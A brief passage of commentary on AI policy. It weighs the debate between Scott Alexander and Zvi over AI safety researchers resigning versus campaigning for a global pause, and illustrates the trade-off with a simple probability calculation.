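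Policy and research also sometimes get in each other's way. The blogger Scott Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to urging companies to stop on their own and their safety-minded staff to quit. He thinks a pause will probably not happen, and that those employees are the best hope of making AI safer if it doesn't. Zvi disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that people who leave and raise the alarm obviously have an effect.

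Suppose that things go well 90% of the time with a pause and 50% of the time without one, and that the chance of a pause is 20%. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 58%. If resignations by safety researchers raised the chance of a pause to 25% but lowered the odds without one to 45%, the overall chance would fall to about 56%. If they lowered those odds by the same amount but raised the chance of a pause to 30%, the overall chance would rise to 58.5%. A researcher deciding whether to resign would have to guess which case is closer to the truth.
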